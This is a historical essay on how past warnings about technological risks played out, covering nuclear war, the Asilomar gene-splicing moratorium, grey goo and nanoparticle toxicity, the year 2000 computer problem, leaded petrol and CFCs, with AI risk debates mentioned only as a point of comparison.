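The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet test of 1949 is only weak evidence that the annual risk was 0.1% rather than 1%. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without a nuclear war would be 0.99^77, or about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 93%. The evidence therefore favours the lower figure by only two to one, even though a war would have been more likely than not at the higher one. It is strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year, at which the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 77 years would be about one in 3,000.

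The record is even less informative about extinction, because nobody would be left to note that a prediction had come true. Survivors could record a famine or a regional collapse, however, so when the famines that some writers predicted for the 1970s did not happen, that was evidence against their predictions.

The list also sets a very high bar for an apocalypse. By Landau-Taylor's account, the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population and so was not one. A warning can concern one of the worst events in history even if that event falls well short of ending civilisation. The Franck committee correctly forecast an arms race. Some of the dangers on the list also shrank because governments acted. Landau-Taylor himself says that wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, so pollution is a poor example of a warning that people could have ignored.

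Close calls are better evidence about the risk of nuclear war than years without incident, but they are hard to interpret. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, the exhausted captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagreed about how close the captain came to giving the order. Historians disagree about whether such episodes show that safeguards worked or that the world was lucky.

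## Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and the year 2000 problem

Nobody can rerun the Cold War to find out whether the world avoided nuclear war because the risk was low, because precautions were good or because of luck. Later alarms about gene splicing, nanotechnology and the year 2000 computer problem are easier to judge. Biologists relaxed their precautions on gene splicing and could observe the results. Engineers never built the self-replicating machines that some people feared from nanotechnology, but governments funded research on a more ordinary hazard from the same field. Some countries spent far more than others on repairing their computers before 2000, so their results can be compared.

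### The gene-splicing moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His group also wanted to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how Berg consulted colleagues and then postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

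Contaminated early polio vaccines had already exposed many people to SV40. By January 1973, when about 100 scientists met to discuss tumour viruses, the records of several million recipients suggested no change in cancer rates. One participant said that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, disagreed, partly because the people who died might have no connection to the research.

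Later that year Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen made gene splicing much easier. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the cut ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way, whatever organism it comes from. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, reported no known violations of this moratorium except in the Soviet Union.

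In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

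| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well-understood hazards, expected to be slight | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that seem no more harmful than their parents | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating an organism that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, weakened bacteria |
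| High | Possible severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were a second barrier in case the first one failed. Biologists would breed strains that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. The meeting's participants also put off some experiments, including copying toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous germs.

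Only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium and, according to the magazine Distillations, later called it "a silly emotional response". A committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for government-funded laboratories.

Berg and colleagues had expected to start with strict rules and adjust them as they learned more. In 1977 specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become an epidemic germ, and at the end of 1978 the NIH made its first substantial cuts to the rules. *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020) draws on the historian Susan Wright for a less flattering explanation of the cuts. Congress considered 16 gene-splicing bills in 1977 and passed none. Once scientists saw that they could block legislation,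 they pushed for looser rules with support from industry, which had begun to invest in the technology.

Commercial pressure may well have sped up the change, but later evidence has supported it. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during most of the controversy, wrote that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared in the following 15 years, and Baltimore said the same after 42 years. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) judged that the dangers had been close to non-existent.

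The precautions can't explain this safety record. Grace found that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, and laboratories dropped most of the other restrictions as the number of experiments grew. If laboratories had done only a million experiments, and each had carried more than about a three-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak, the chance of seeing no outbreaks would have been less than 5%. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less novel than they had seemed in 1974.

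The record is reassuring about ordinary gene splicing but not about every engineered organism. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single immune-system gene to mousepox, which they hoped would make mice infertile, had created a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. The experiment was close to the kind that scientists at the Asilomar meeting had wanted to postpone.

### Costs and benefits of the precautions

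The rules delayed some useful research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to go to Porton Down, a British biological defence centre, because the work required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. The team's samples became contaminated and the trip failed.

But the precautions also protected people from germs that were already in laboratories. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling microbes, and some transferred cultures by sucking them into a glass tube with only a cotton plug between the culture and their mouths. Berg and the geneticist George Church both told Grace that better physical safety was one of the meeting's most important results. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the meeting also influenced the biosafety levels that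 laboratories use today. Natural organisms justified more care. Smallpox virus from British laboratories killed two people in 1973 and another in 1978.

This looks like complementarity, but between a speculative risk and a demonstrated one rather than a distant risk and a near one. The feared experiments were possible in 1974, and Baltimore told Grace that people at Asilomar spent little time on dangers more than about five years away. That is partly why AI Impacts gave the meeting a lower score for early action than Szilard's campaign.

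### What the Asilomar meeting left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and scarcely discussed commerce. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who complained that they had defined the issue as a technical problem in need of "a technical fix". Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking the meeting to extend the moratorium until the public had more say. Participants received copies but did not formally discuss the letter.

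Asilomar's omission of biological weapons looks worst in hindsight. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union had recently started a large secret programme to develop them, and that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved. In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The bacteria were a natural strain, so no rule about gene splicing would have prevented the accident.

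Commercial interests were also more involved than most participants knew. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the technique. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* notes that the Asilomar rules covered academic research and that standards for the biotechnology industry's products came later.

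The organisers defended leaving out weapons mainly on the grounds that an international treaty had banned biological weapons in 1972. Baltimore later said they had believed "somewhat naively" that everyone would keep to it (quoted in Jacobsen (2026), *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*). South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) calls the treaty a pretext and says the organisers excluded weapons because they expected the subject to cause an alarmist overreaction. On ethics, Berg has written that time was short and that engineering human genes was too speculative to discuss in 1975. In his 2017 talk, Baltimore said that decisions about altering human genes needed more public involvement than the Asilomar process allowed.

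The narrow agenda seems to have been mostly a choice of scope. There is little sign that the focus on laboratory safety reduced attention to human genetics, one of the omitted subjects. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* cites a May 1973 medical magazine that already described human genetic engineering as widely discussed among laypeople and scientists, and a US presidential commission published a report on it in 1982. The biologists had a few days to decide what to do about the paused experiments, and they might not have agreed on anything if they had also debated eugenics and war.

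There is slightly better evidence that concern about one kind of weapon crowded out concern about another. Baltimore told Grace that worry about engineered weapons had probably reduced concern about natural ones, which he thought were still more effective. This is one participant's impression, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. Even a long debate on weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped a programme that the Soviet government was hiding.

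### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar with a much wider agenda. It included biological weapons, AI in biology, the release of engineered organisms, public control of biotechnology and "mirror life". Mirror life refers to hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, and people and animals might have no defence against them.

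Participants at the meeting spent three months drafting 27 "entreaties" rather than a single conclusion, and each needed support from only 10% of those who attended. One condemned biological weapons, a subject omitted in 1975. Others proposed ways to assess environmental releases and to govern biological AI. Two just set out both sides of the argument over using biotechnology in conservation.

Although the organisers of the 2025 meeting had drawn attention to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, Cobb reports that participants hardly discussed them and did not debate the genetic engineering of human embryos at all. The 1975 meeting had produced rules that American laboratories could use the next day, whereas the 2025 meeting considered many more risks but agreed on much less about any of them. A broad agenda may be fairer to neglected risks, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will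 act on them.

### Grey goo

Nanotechnology is the closest earlier parallel to the dispute over AI, because the field raised two competing concerns under the same name: a speculative catastrophe and a mundane present hazard. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If copying took 1,000 seconds, the number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one into about 69 billion. If materials didn't run out, the copies would outweigh the Earth in under two days. Drexler warned that escaped machines might consume all living things, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

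In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a much wider audience with an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that people should give up research on the most dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because a self-replicating technology could do unlimited damage after a single mistake.

Other scientists questioned whether the machines were possible and how quickly the disaster could happen. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too thick and sticky to place single atoms. Drexler answered that his designs didn't need such fingers. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who took the danger seriously, calculated in 2000 that machines slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would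 need some 20 months to consume the living world. Faster machines would give off more heat, which would make them easier to detect. This would give people time to respond, but not necessarily the means to stop the machines.

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that the focus on runaway machines was a distraction. They wrote that molecular manufacturing did not require free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could make the parts for another factory while staying fixed in place and relying on outside instructions and specially prepared chemicals, so it could not run wild. Someone would have to build a runaway replicator on purpose, and that would be hard. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

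Drexler and Phoenix mainly worried that governments would use molecular factories to make new weapons in huge quantities and start an arms race. They thought one distant risk was taking attention from a more serious distant risk. People sometimes cite this as proof that the distant risk distracted everyone from the near one, but that was not the main complaint.

### Nanoparticles and the money for studying them

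Companies were already putting tiny manufactured particles into sunscreens, clothing and sports equipment. A gram of particles 10 nanometres wide has 100 times the surface area of a gram of the same material in particles 1,000 nanometres wide, so it can be much more reactive. Very small particles can also travel deep into the lungs. By 2004 toxicologists had found that carbon nanotubes, thin and extremely strong cylinders of carbon, could damage the lungs of mice and rats.

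Fears of self-replicating machines and of toxic particles entered British politics together in 2003. In January the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, warned about both and called for a moratorium on manufactured nanomaterials. Newspapers soon reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, although he later denied having used the phrase. In June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the whole field of nanotechnology.

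The July 2004 report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest among industry or mainstream scientists in making them. It concentrated on free nanoparticles and nanotubes. The two academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat these as hazardous, that everyone avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible, and that regulators assess them as new chemicals even if the same material was already on sale in larger pieces. They also asked the government for £5 million to £6 million a year over ten years for a research centre on the risks.

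The British government accepted many of the recommendations but refused to fund the centre. In 2007 its own Council for Science and Technology found that the government had spent an average of about £600,000 a year on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials, roughly a tenth of what the academies had requested.

Funding grew much faster in the United States. The federal government reported spending about $35 million on nanotechnology's health and environmental risks in 2005, $68 million in 2008 and around $90 million in 2010. This spending rose from about 3% to nearly 5% of the federal nanotechnology budget, so the growth was not just due to a larger total. Congress's audit office found that about 18% of the money counted for 2006 had gone to projects that were not mainly about risk, so the reported figures are slightly too high. No comparable official figure exists for the years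 before 2005, although several agencies started their first programmes in 2003 and 2004, at the height of the grey goo debate.

Funding for research on the present hazard, the toxicity of nanomaterials, rose in the United States but stayed well below what the academies thought necessary in Britain. Research on grey goo can't have diverted much money from toxicology in either country, since governments spent almost nothing on it. Congress did ask for one study of responsible development, in 2003, that was to cover self-replicating machines.

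Grey goo does not seem to have dominated public concern, at least in the United States. In a 2004 survey by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, Americans most often chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices as the risk to avoid, ahead of runaway robots and inhaled particles. Grey goo may still have drawn attention away from toxicity.

The publicity over Prince Charles could even have helped, because it preceded the British study by only a few weeks and the study turned that attention towards particles. But British ministers might have commissioned the study anyway, since a government advisory group had already called for a public debate on nanotechnology's risks in January 2003 and ministers remembered the public backlash against genetically modified food.

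Drexler made the opposite complaint. In 2004 he argued that the leaders of the American programme had redefined "nanotechnology" to exclude his machines because they feared that public alarm would threaten their funding. If he was right, work on the distant risk suffered because officials were protecting their budget, not because they cared more about people inhaling particles.

Nanotechnology is an imperfect guide to AI. Most chemists doubted that assemblers could exist, and nobody has built one, whereas many leading AI researchers take catastrophic risks seriously and AI has advanced quickly. The case shows that funding to address present hazards can grow during a prominent debate about the end of the world, but not whether it would have grown faster without the debate.

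The recorded harm from manufactured nanoparticles is small, but it is hard to measure. In 2006 about 100 Germans had breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles. Chinese doctors reported in 2009 that seven workers had fallen ill, and two of them had died, after breathing paint fumes that contained nanoparticles, but other scientists blamed the unventilated room and the other chemicals. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused the same early damage in the body cavity of mice as asbestos does, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. If nanotubes cause cancer as slowly as asbestos does, much of the evidence would not have appeared yet.

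Loke found that the nanotechnology field's attempts to regulate itself failed, and suggests that the risks weren't visible enough. In gene splicing, by contrast, a specific experiment alarmed the people who were about to do it.

### The repair of the world's computers

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive computer memory by storing only the last two digits of each year. In 2000, such a program would subtract 98 from 00 and calculate that an account opened in 1998 was minus 98 years old. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, published a warning in 1971, but few people acted on it, partly because people expected to replace the software long before 2000. Much of it was still running in the mid-1990s, when the once-distant risk was only a few years away.

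The consultancy Gartner estimated that year 2000 repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. In November 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion for 1995 to 2001, or $365 per person. That was about 1% of one year's national output, so the repairs were worthwhile if they averted a larger loss on average. Part of the money bought new computers that firms would have needed soon anyway. But many firms postponed other computer projects while they fixed date problems, a modest example of a near risk crowding out other work.

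Unrepaired systems did fail. In the late 1990s a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers, which had crashed more than 100 times, often because a customer's credit card expired in 2000. In the last days of 1999 about 10,000 card machines in British shops stopped working because they checked dates a few days ahead, in 2000. On 1 January 2000 the Pentagon lost the ability to process images from some spy satellites, and took several days to recover it fully.

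The worst documented harm was less visible. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and between January and May 2000 about 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Some later had babies with the condition. But the bug caused no long blackouts, plane crashes or bank runs anywhere.

### Countries that spent little

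If repairs had prevented a disaster, countries that made few repairs should have suffered one. In 1998 Gartner predicted that 15% of companies and government agencies in the best-prepared countries, such as the United States and Britain, would have at least one failure in a critical system. It predicted 66% for the least prepared, which included Russia and China. The US State Department was worried enough to let non-essential staff leave Russia before the new year. Italy set up its national committee only about a year before the deadline.

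None of these countries had noticeably more trouble than the United States. The economist John Quiggin, who studied the episode from Australia, concluded that most of the spending had been unnecessary. He thought organisations should have repaired the few systems where failure would be dangerous and fixed the rest if they broke. He also pointed to small businesses and schools in the United States, many of which had done little and had few problems. That comparison is useful because differences between countries can't explain the result.

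No other case in this history comes so close to having a control group, but the comparison can mislead in several ways.

Russia and China depended less on computers, and people there were more used to running equipment by hand. These are good reasons not to compare them with the United States, but they hardly apply to Italy or South Korea, which also seem to have spent relatively little.

A more serious problem is that the repairs crossed borders. Companies such as Microsoft and IBM corrected their products for customers everywhere, so an Italian firm could benefit from work that American customers had demanded and largely paid for. Comparing the two countries would therefore make the repairs look useless even if they worked. Small firms and schools in the United States benefited in the same way, because they mostly used standard software. But corrected products could not repair the programs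 that large organisations had written for themselves, and fixing those accounted for much of the cost.

Low spending also didn't always mean little protection. John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, explained that countries that started late had learned from the early ones which tests they could skip. Engineers had feared that date errors in the chips inside lifts, pumps and power stations would stop the machines. After a great deal of checking, they found that very few of these chips used the date in a way that mattered, and late starters could use this finding without paying for the checks. Banks in most countries had also made repairs under pressure from their regulators, regardless of what the rest of the economy had done.

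The count of year 2000 failures is incomplete. A company had no reason to announce that its invoices were wrong for a week, and nobody recorded such errors in the same way in every country. Many small failures could therefore be missing from the count, but not one as large as the collapse of a power grid.

Together, these points weaken Quiggin's conclusion but don't overturn it. The quiet new year in Italy and Russia is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts, and suggests that rich countries could have spent less. It doesn't show how much less, because nobody knows what would have happened if the United States had not paid for repairs that everyone else used.

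### Which alarms were false

People feared more than one harm in each of the three cases, and the verdicts on those harms differ. A harm counts as prevented only if there is evidence that people removed a real hazard.

| Feared harm | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics or cancer from ordinary gene splicing | False alarm | No outbreak after laboratories relaxed the rules |
| Grey goo soon after 2000 | False alarm | Nobody had the technology or was close to it |
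| Grey goo at some later date | Cannot be scored | Nobody has built an assembler to test |
| Disease from manufactured nanoparticles | Cannot be told apart | Some types harm animals, but human exposure has been low and the follow-up short |
| Date errors in banking, billing and records | Prevention | Programmers found and corrected the errors, and similar systems failed without repair |
| Widespread failure of power stations and other machines because of their chips | Mostly a false alarm | Tests found few dangerous faults, and countries that tested little had no disasters |

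Some of the money spent on the year 2000 problem prevented failures and some went on a false alarm, but nobody can say how much went to each. The prevention paradox, in which successful prevention makes the threat look exaggerated, applies to banks that repaired their ledgers, but it does little to justify the work of engineers who spent 1999 testing lifts that never used the date.

A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. In 1974, biologists paused a few kinds of gene-splicing experiment for several months, and then wrote rules that they could loosen as they learned more. Scientists disagree about whether those biologists should have known that gene splicing was safe. The main fault in their handling of the risk was that the rules took almost four years to loosen.

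## Leaded petrol, refrigerants and antibiotics

Leaded petrol, refrigerants and antibiotics each led to a large harm, usually long after people had dealt with a more urgent problem. By contrast, gene splicing has caused no epidemic, and nobody has built a machine that could turn the world into grey goo.

How much blame a society deserves for a harm depends on what people knew at the time. A harm is unforeseen if nobody knows enough to predict it. It is foreseen and disbelieved if someone gives a correct warning but the people in charge don't believe it. It is foreseen and outweighed if they accept that the harm may come but care more about a present benefit. An unforeseen harm is not evidence that a society neglects the future, because no society can set priorities for a danger nobody has thought of.

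### The poisonings of 1924

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped "knock", the badly timed burning that limited the power of car engines. Several scientists warned the company before it sold any, according to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005). When the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might be a "serious menace to public health", Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

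The first people to die were the workers who made the additive. They breathed concentrated vapour when they had to open the reactors between batches. In October 1924 men at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and at least five died. Workers called one DuPont plant the "house of butterflies" because poisoned men hallucinated winged insects. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 its supplier, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, suspended sales.

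Two weeks later the Surgeon General held a one-day conference in Washington, recorded in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). By then 11 workers had died. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, thought factories could make the additive reasonably safely, because managers controlled everyone who handled it. He thought garage owners and drivers were more like house painters, who worked alone and often ignored warnings. Governments had found painters so hard to regulate that they were starting to remove lead from paint instead. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, asked "how are you going to control the whole country?"

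Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, considered exhaust a far greater problem than the manufacture of the additive. Americans were expected to use 15 billion gallons of petrol in a year. If all of it contained the additive, cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead across the country, or roughly three grams per gallon. Aub wanted a thorough investigation before sales resumed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an earlier speech by the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who predicted that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

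Frank Howard, speaking for the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might take a car 50% further on each gallon. He said that facts, not fears, should decide the matter. His case rested partly on another, distant risk, an American oil shortage that many experts expected within a few decades. That forecast was wrong about the timing, but people at the conference had reason to take it seriously.

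Midgley and his employers had much less excuse for claiming that nothing else would work. Kovarik shows that their own laboratory had found that alcohol and benzene also prevented knock, and that Standard Oil was selling a benzene blend. But alcohol had to make up 10% to 20% of each gallon, and anyone could make it, whereas Midgley had calculated that the lead additive could earn about $36 million a year. Some later writers have doubted that any alternative was as cheap, which is a better defence than the claim that none existed.

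### The study that cleared leaded petrol

Two health officials at the conference proposed stopping sales until a committee had studied the danger to the public. Another delegate objected that stopping sales would make it impossible to study filling-station workers. In its final resolution, the conference merely praised the company's decision to suspend sales and asked for a report by January.

The Surgeon General's committee (1926) had seven members and about seven months to do its work. Its investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, where drivers had used leaded petrol longest. Doctors checked the men for symptoms of poisoning without knowing which group each belonged to, and laboratories measured the lead in the men's stools.

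| Group | Men | Share with over 0.3 mg of lead per gram of stool ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and petrol workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and petrol workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Workers in two factories with dangerous lead dust | 61 | 83% |

Men who handled leaded petrol in garages seemed to be absorbing a little more lead, but none had definite symptoms. The committee therefore found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel. It also warned that the men had used it for only about two years, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It asked Congress to pay for further research.

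This was a careful study for its time, but it could not show that the fuel was safe. If 2.2% of such men developed poisoning within two years, a study of 134 exposed men would still have a 5% chance of finding no cases. A labour representative at the conference had counted about 767,000 drivers and garage workers, and 2.2% of them is roughly 17,000 people. The study also included no children, and nobody had followed an adult for longer than about three years.

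Officials dealt with the acute hazard more thoroughly than the chronic one. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) contains proposed state rules for making, blending and selling the additive. The rules for garages were mainly to prevent carbon monoxide poisoning. Manufacturers enclosed their equipment, improved ventilation and had doctors check their workers, and serious poisonings became much rarer. Factory owners could see who was ill and change the process, but drivers could not control what they breathed in traffic. Henderson thought 999 in 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise poisoning by inhaled lead.

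Sales resumed in 1926, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

### Forty years of industry research

The government did not fund the continuing investigation that the committee had requested. For about four decades, most research on the health effects of lead came from a laboratory run by Robert Kehoe, who was also the Ethyl company's medical director. Kehoe argued that lead in the body was natural and did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

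Part of his case was that people who had never used leaded petrol also had lead in their bodies. He had reported this in 1925 about men from Columbus, Ohio, and Edsall had dismissed it as a mistake. But these men may have taken in lead from other sources, such as paint, pipes and food. Comparing them with petrol workers could at best show the effect of a little extra lead, not whether the ordinary amount was harmless.

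Clair Patterson, a geochemist, found a better comparison while trying to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the modern environment kept contaminating his samples, so he learned to exclude it and to estimate how much lead the environment had contained before industry. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper, thought it so wrong that the journal should publish it for others to refute. Later measurements of ice and ocean sediment supported Patterson.

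Scientists had therefore foreseen chronic poisoning of the public before leaded petrol became universal. Officials who trusted Kehoe did not believe the warning, and the companies had a profitable product to protect. The form of the harm was harder to predict. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence that low exposures reduce children's IQ to 1979, and *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that few laboratories could measure small amounts of lead until about 1970. The committee can be excused for not knowing about the effect on IQ in 1926, but the government should not have left the question to the seller.

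There is little sign that concern for the factory workers crowded out concern for the public. The workers' deaths put leaded petrol on the front pages and led to the federal conference, so without them the fuel might have spread with even less scrutiny. However, the poisonings may have misled investigators by encouraging them to look for milder cases of the same poisoning in garages. The later neglect of the public risk had more to do with who paid for the research.

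### The end of leaded petrol, and its toll

In February 1972 the EPA first proposed limiting lead in petrol on health grounds, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Few studies yet supported the proposal, and its author struggled to find scientists who would back it in public. Although people couldn't see lead pollution, action against visible smog helped to remove it, because American carmakers fitted catalytic converters from 1975 to clean up exhaust, and lead ruins them.

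The United States had removed most of the lead from its petrol by 1986 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Most of the European Union followed in 2000. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) reports that Algeria was the last country to stop using it, in 2021. The paper also cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American health authorities now recommend action at 3.5 micrograms.

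*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million living Americans were exposed to high levels of lead as young children. According to Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024), the researchers estimated each generation's exposure from surveys of lead in children's blood, records of leaded petrol use and population statistics. They then converted the exposure into lost IQ, using the relationship found in studies of children. McFarland and colleagues put the total at 824 million IQ points for Americans alive in 2015, an average of about 2.6 per person. Some of the lead came from paint and pipes, so petrol does not account for all of the loss.

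A drop of 2.6 IQ points would be hard to notice in one child, but it matters more across a population. If IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering everyone's score by 2.6 points raises the share of people below 70 from about 2.3% to 3.4%, an increase of nearly half.

Estimates of deaths are much less certain, and they cover lead from every source, including batteries, paint and old pollution. The international Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 850,000 deaths in 2019 to high blood pressure caused by lead. WYSO (2023) reports that the economists Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana reached 5.5 million by adding other effects on the heart and arteries. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* answers "Probably, Yes", but says the evidence that lead causes heart disease is weaker than the evidence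 that it harms children's intelligence. For 2021, *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* gives 1.48 million deaths, with an uncertainty range from below zero to 3.1 million. Lead may well kill over a million people a year, but nobody can yet say how many of those deaths are due to petrol.

### Safer refrigerators

Midgley's next major project solved a real safety problem. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which were poisonous if they leaked. Ammonia and methyl chloride were also flammable. Methyl chloride was especially dangerous in a home because people could hardly smell it. Doctors in Chicago reported 29 poisonings from domestic refrigerators in 1928 and 1929, ten of them fatal. The fumes in the Cleveland Clinic disaster of 1929, which killed more than 120 people, came from burning X-ray film, although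 popular histories sometimes count it as a refrigerant accident.

In 1928 General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Midgley to find a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable. His team chose a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 he inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists and used it to blow out a candle. He had given reporters a similar demonstration in 1924 by pouring tetraethyl lead over his hands, but the CFC, unlike the lead compound, was safe to handle. CFCs replaced the poisonous gases in most homes, and the near risk largely disappeared, although nobody has counted the lives saved.

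CFCs seemed ideal refrigerants because they reacted with almost nothing. Nobody foresaw that they would later damage the ozone layer. In 1930 scientists had only just worked out how sunlight makes ozone, and they did not measure CFCs in the open air until the early 1970s.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained why this stability was dangerous. Rowland set out the argument for general readers in the EPA Journal's *Our Fragile Atmosphere*. Because nothing near the ground destroys CFCs, they drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

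Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react again, and on average one atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, causing skin cancer and cataracts.

The common CFCs also stay in the air for an estimated 75 to 110 years on average. With a lifetime of 100 years, about 61% of the gas in the air would remain 50 years after all emissions stopped. If governments had waited for clear damage before acting, that damage would have continued for decades.

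### From a theory to a treaty

Many manufacturers disbelieved the warning, but some of the public stopped buying spray cans at once. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Pressure then weakened. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of over 16%, but in 1984 it predicted only 2% to 4%, and manufacturers scaled back their search for substitutes.

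In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. None of the models had predicted this "ozone hole", because they left out reactions on icy clouds. Molina and Rowland had been right about the danger, but the damage came sooner than expected and in an unexpected place.

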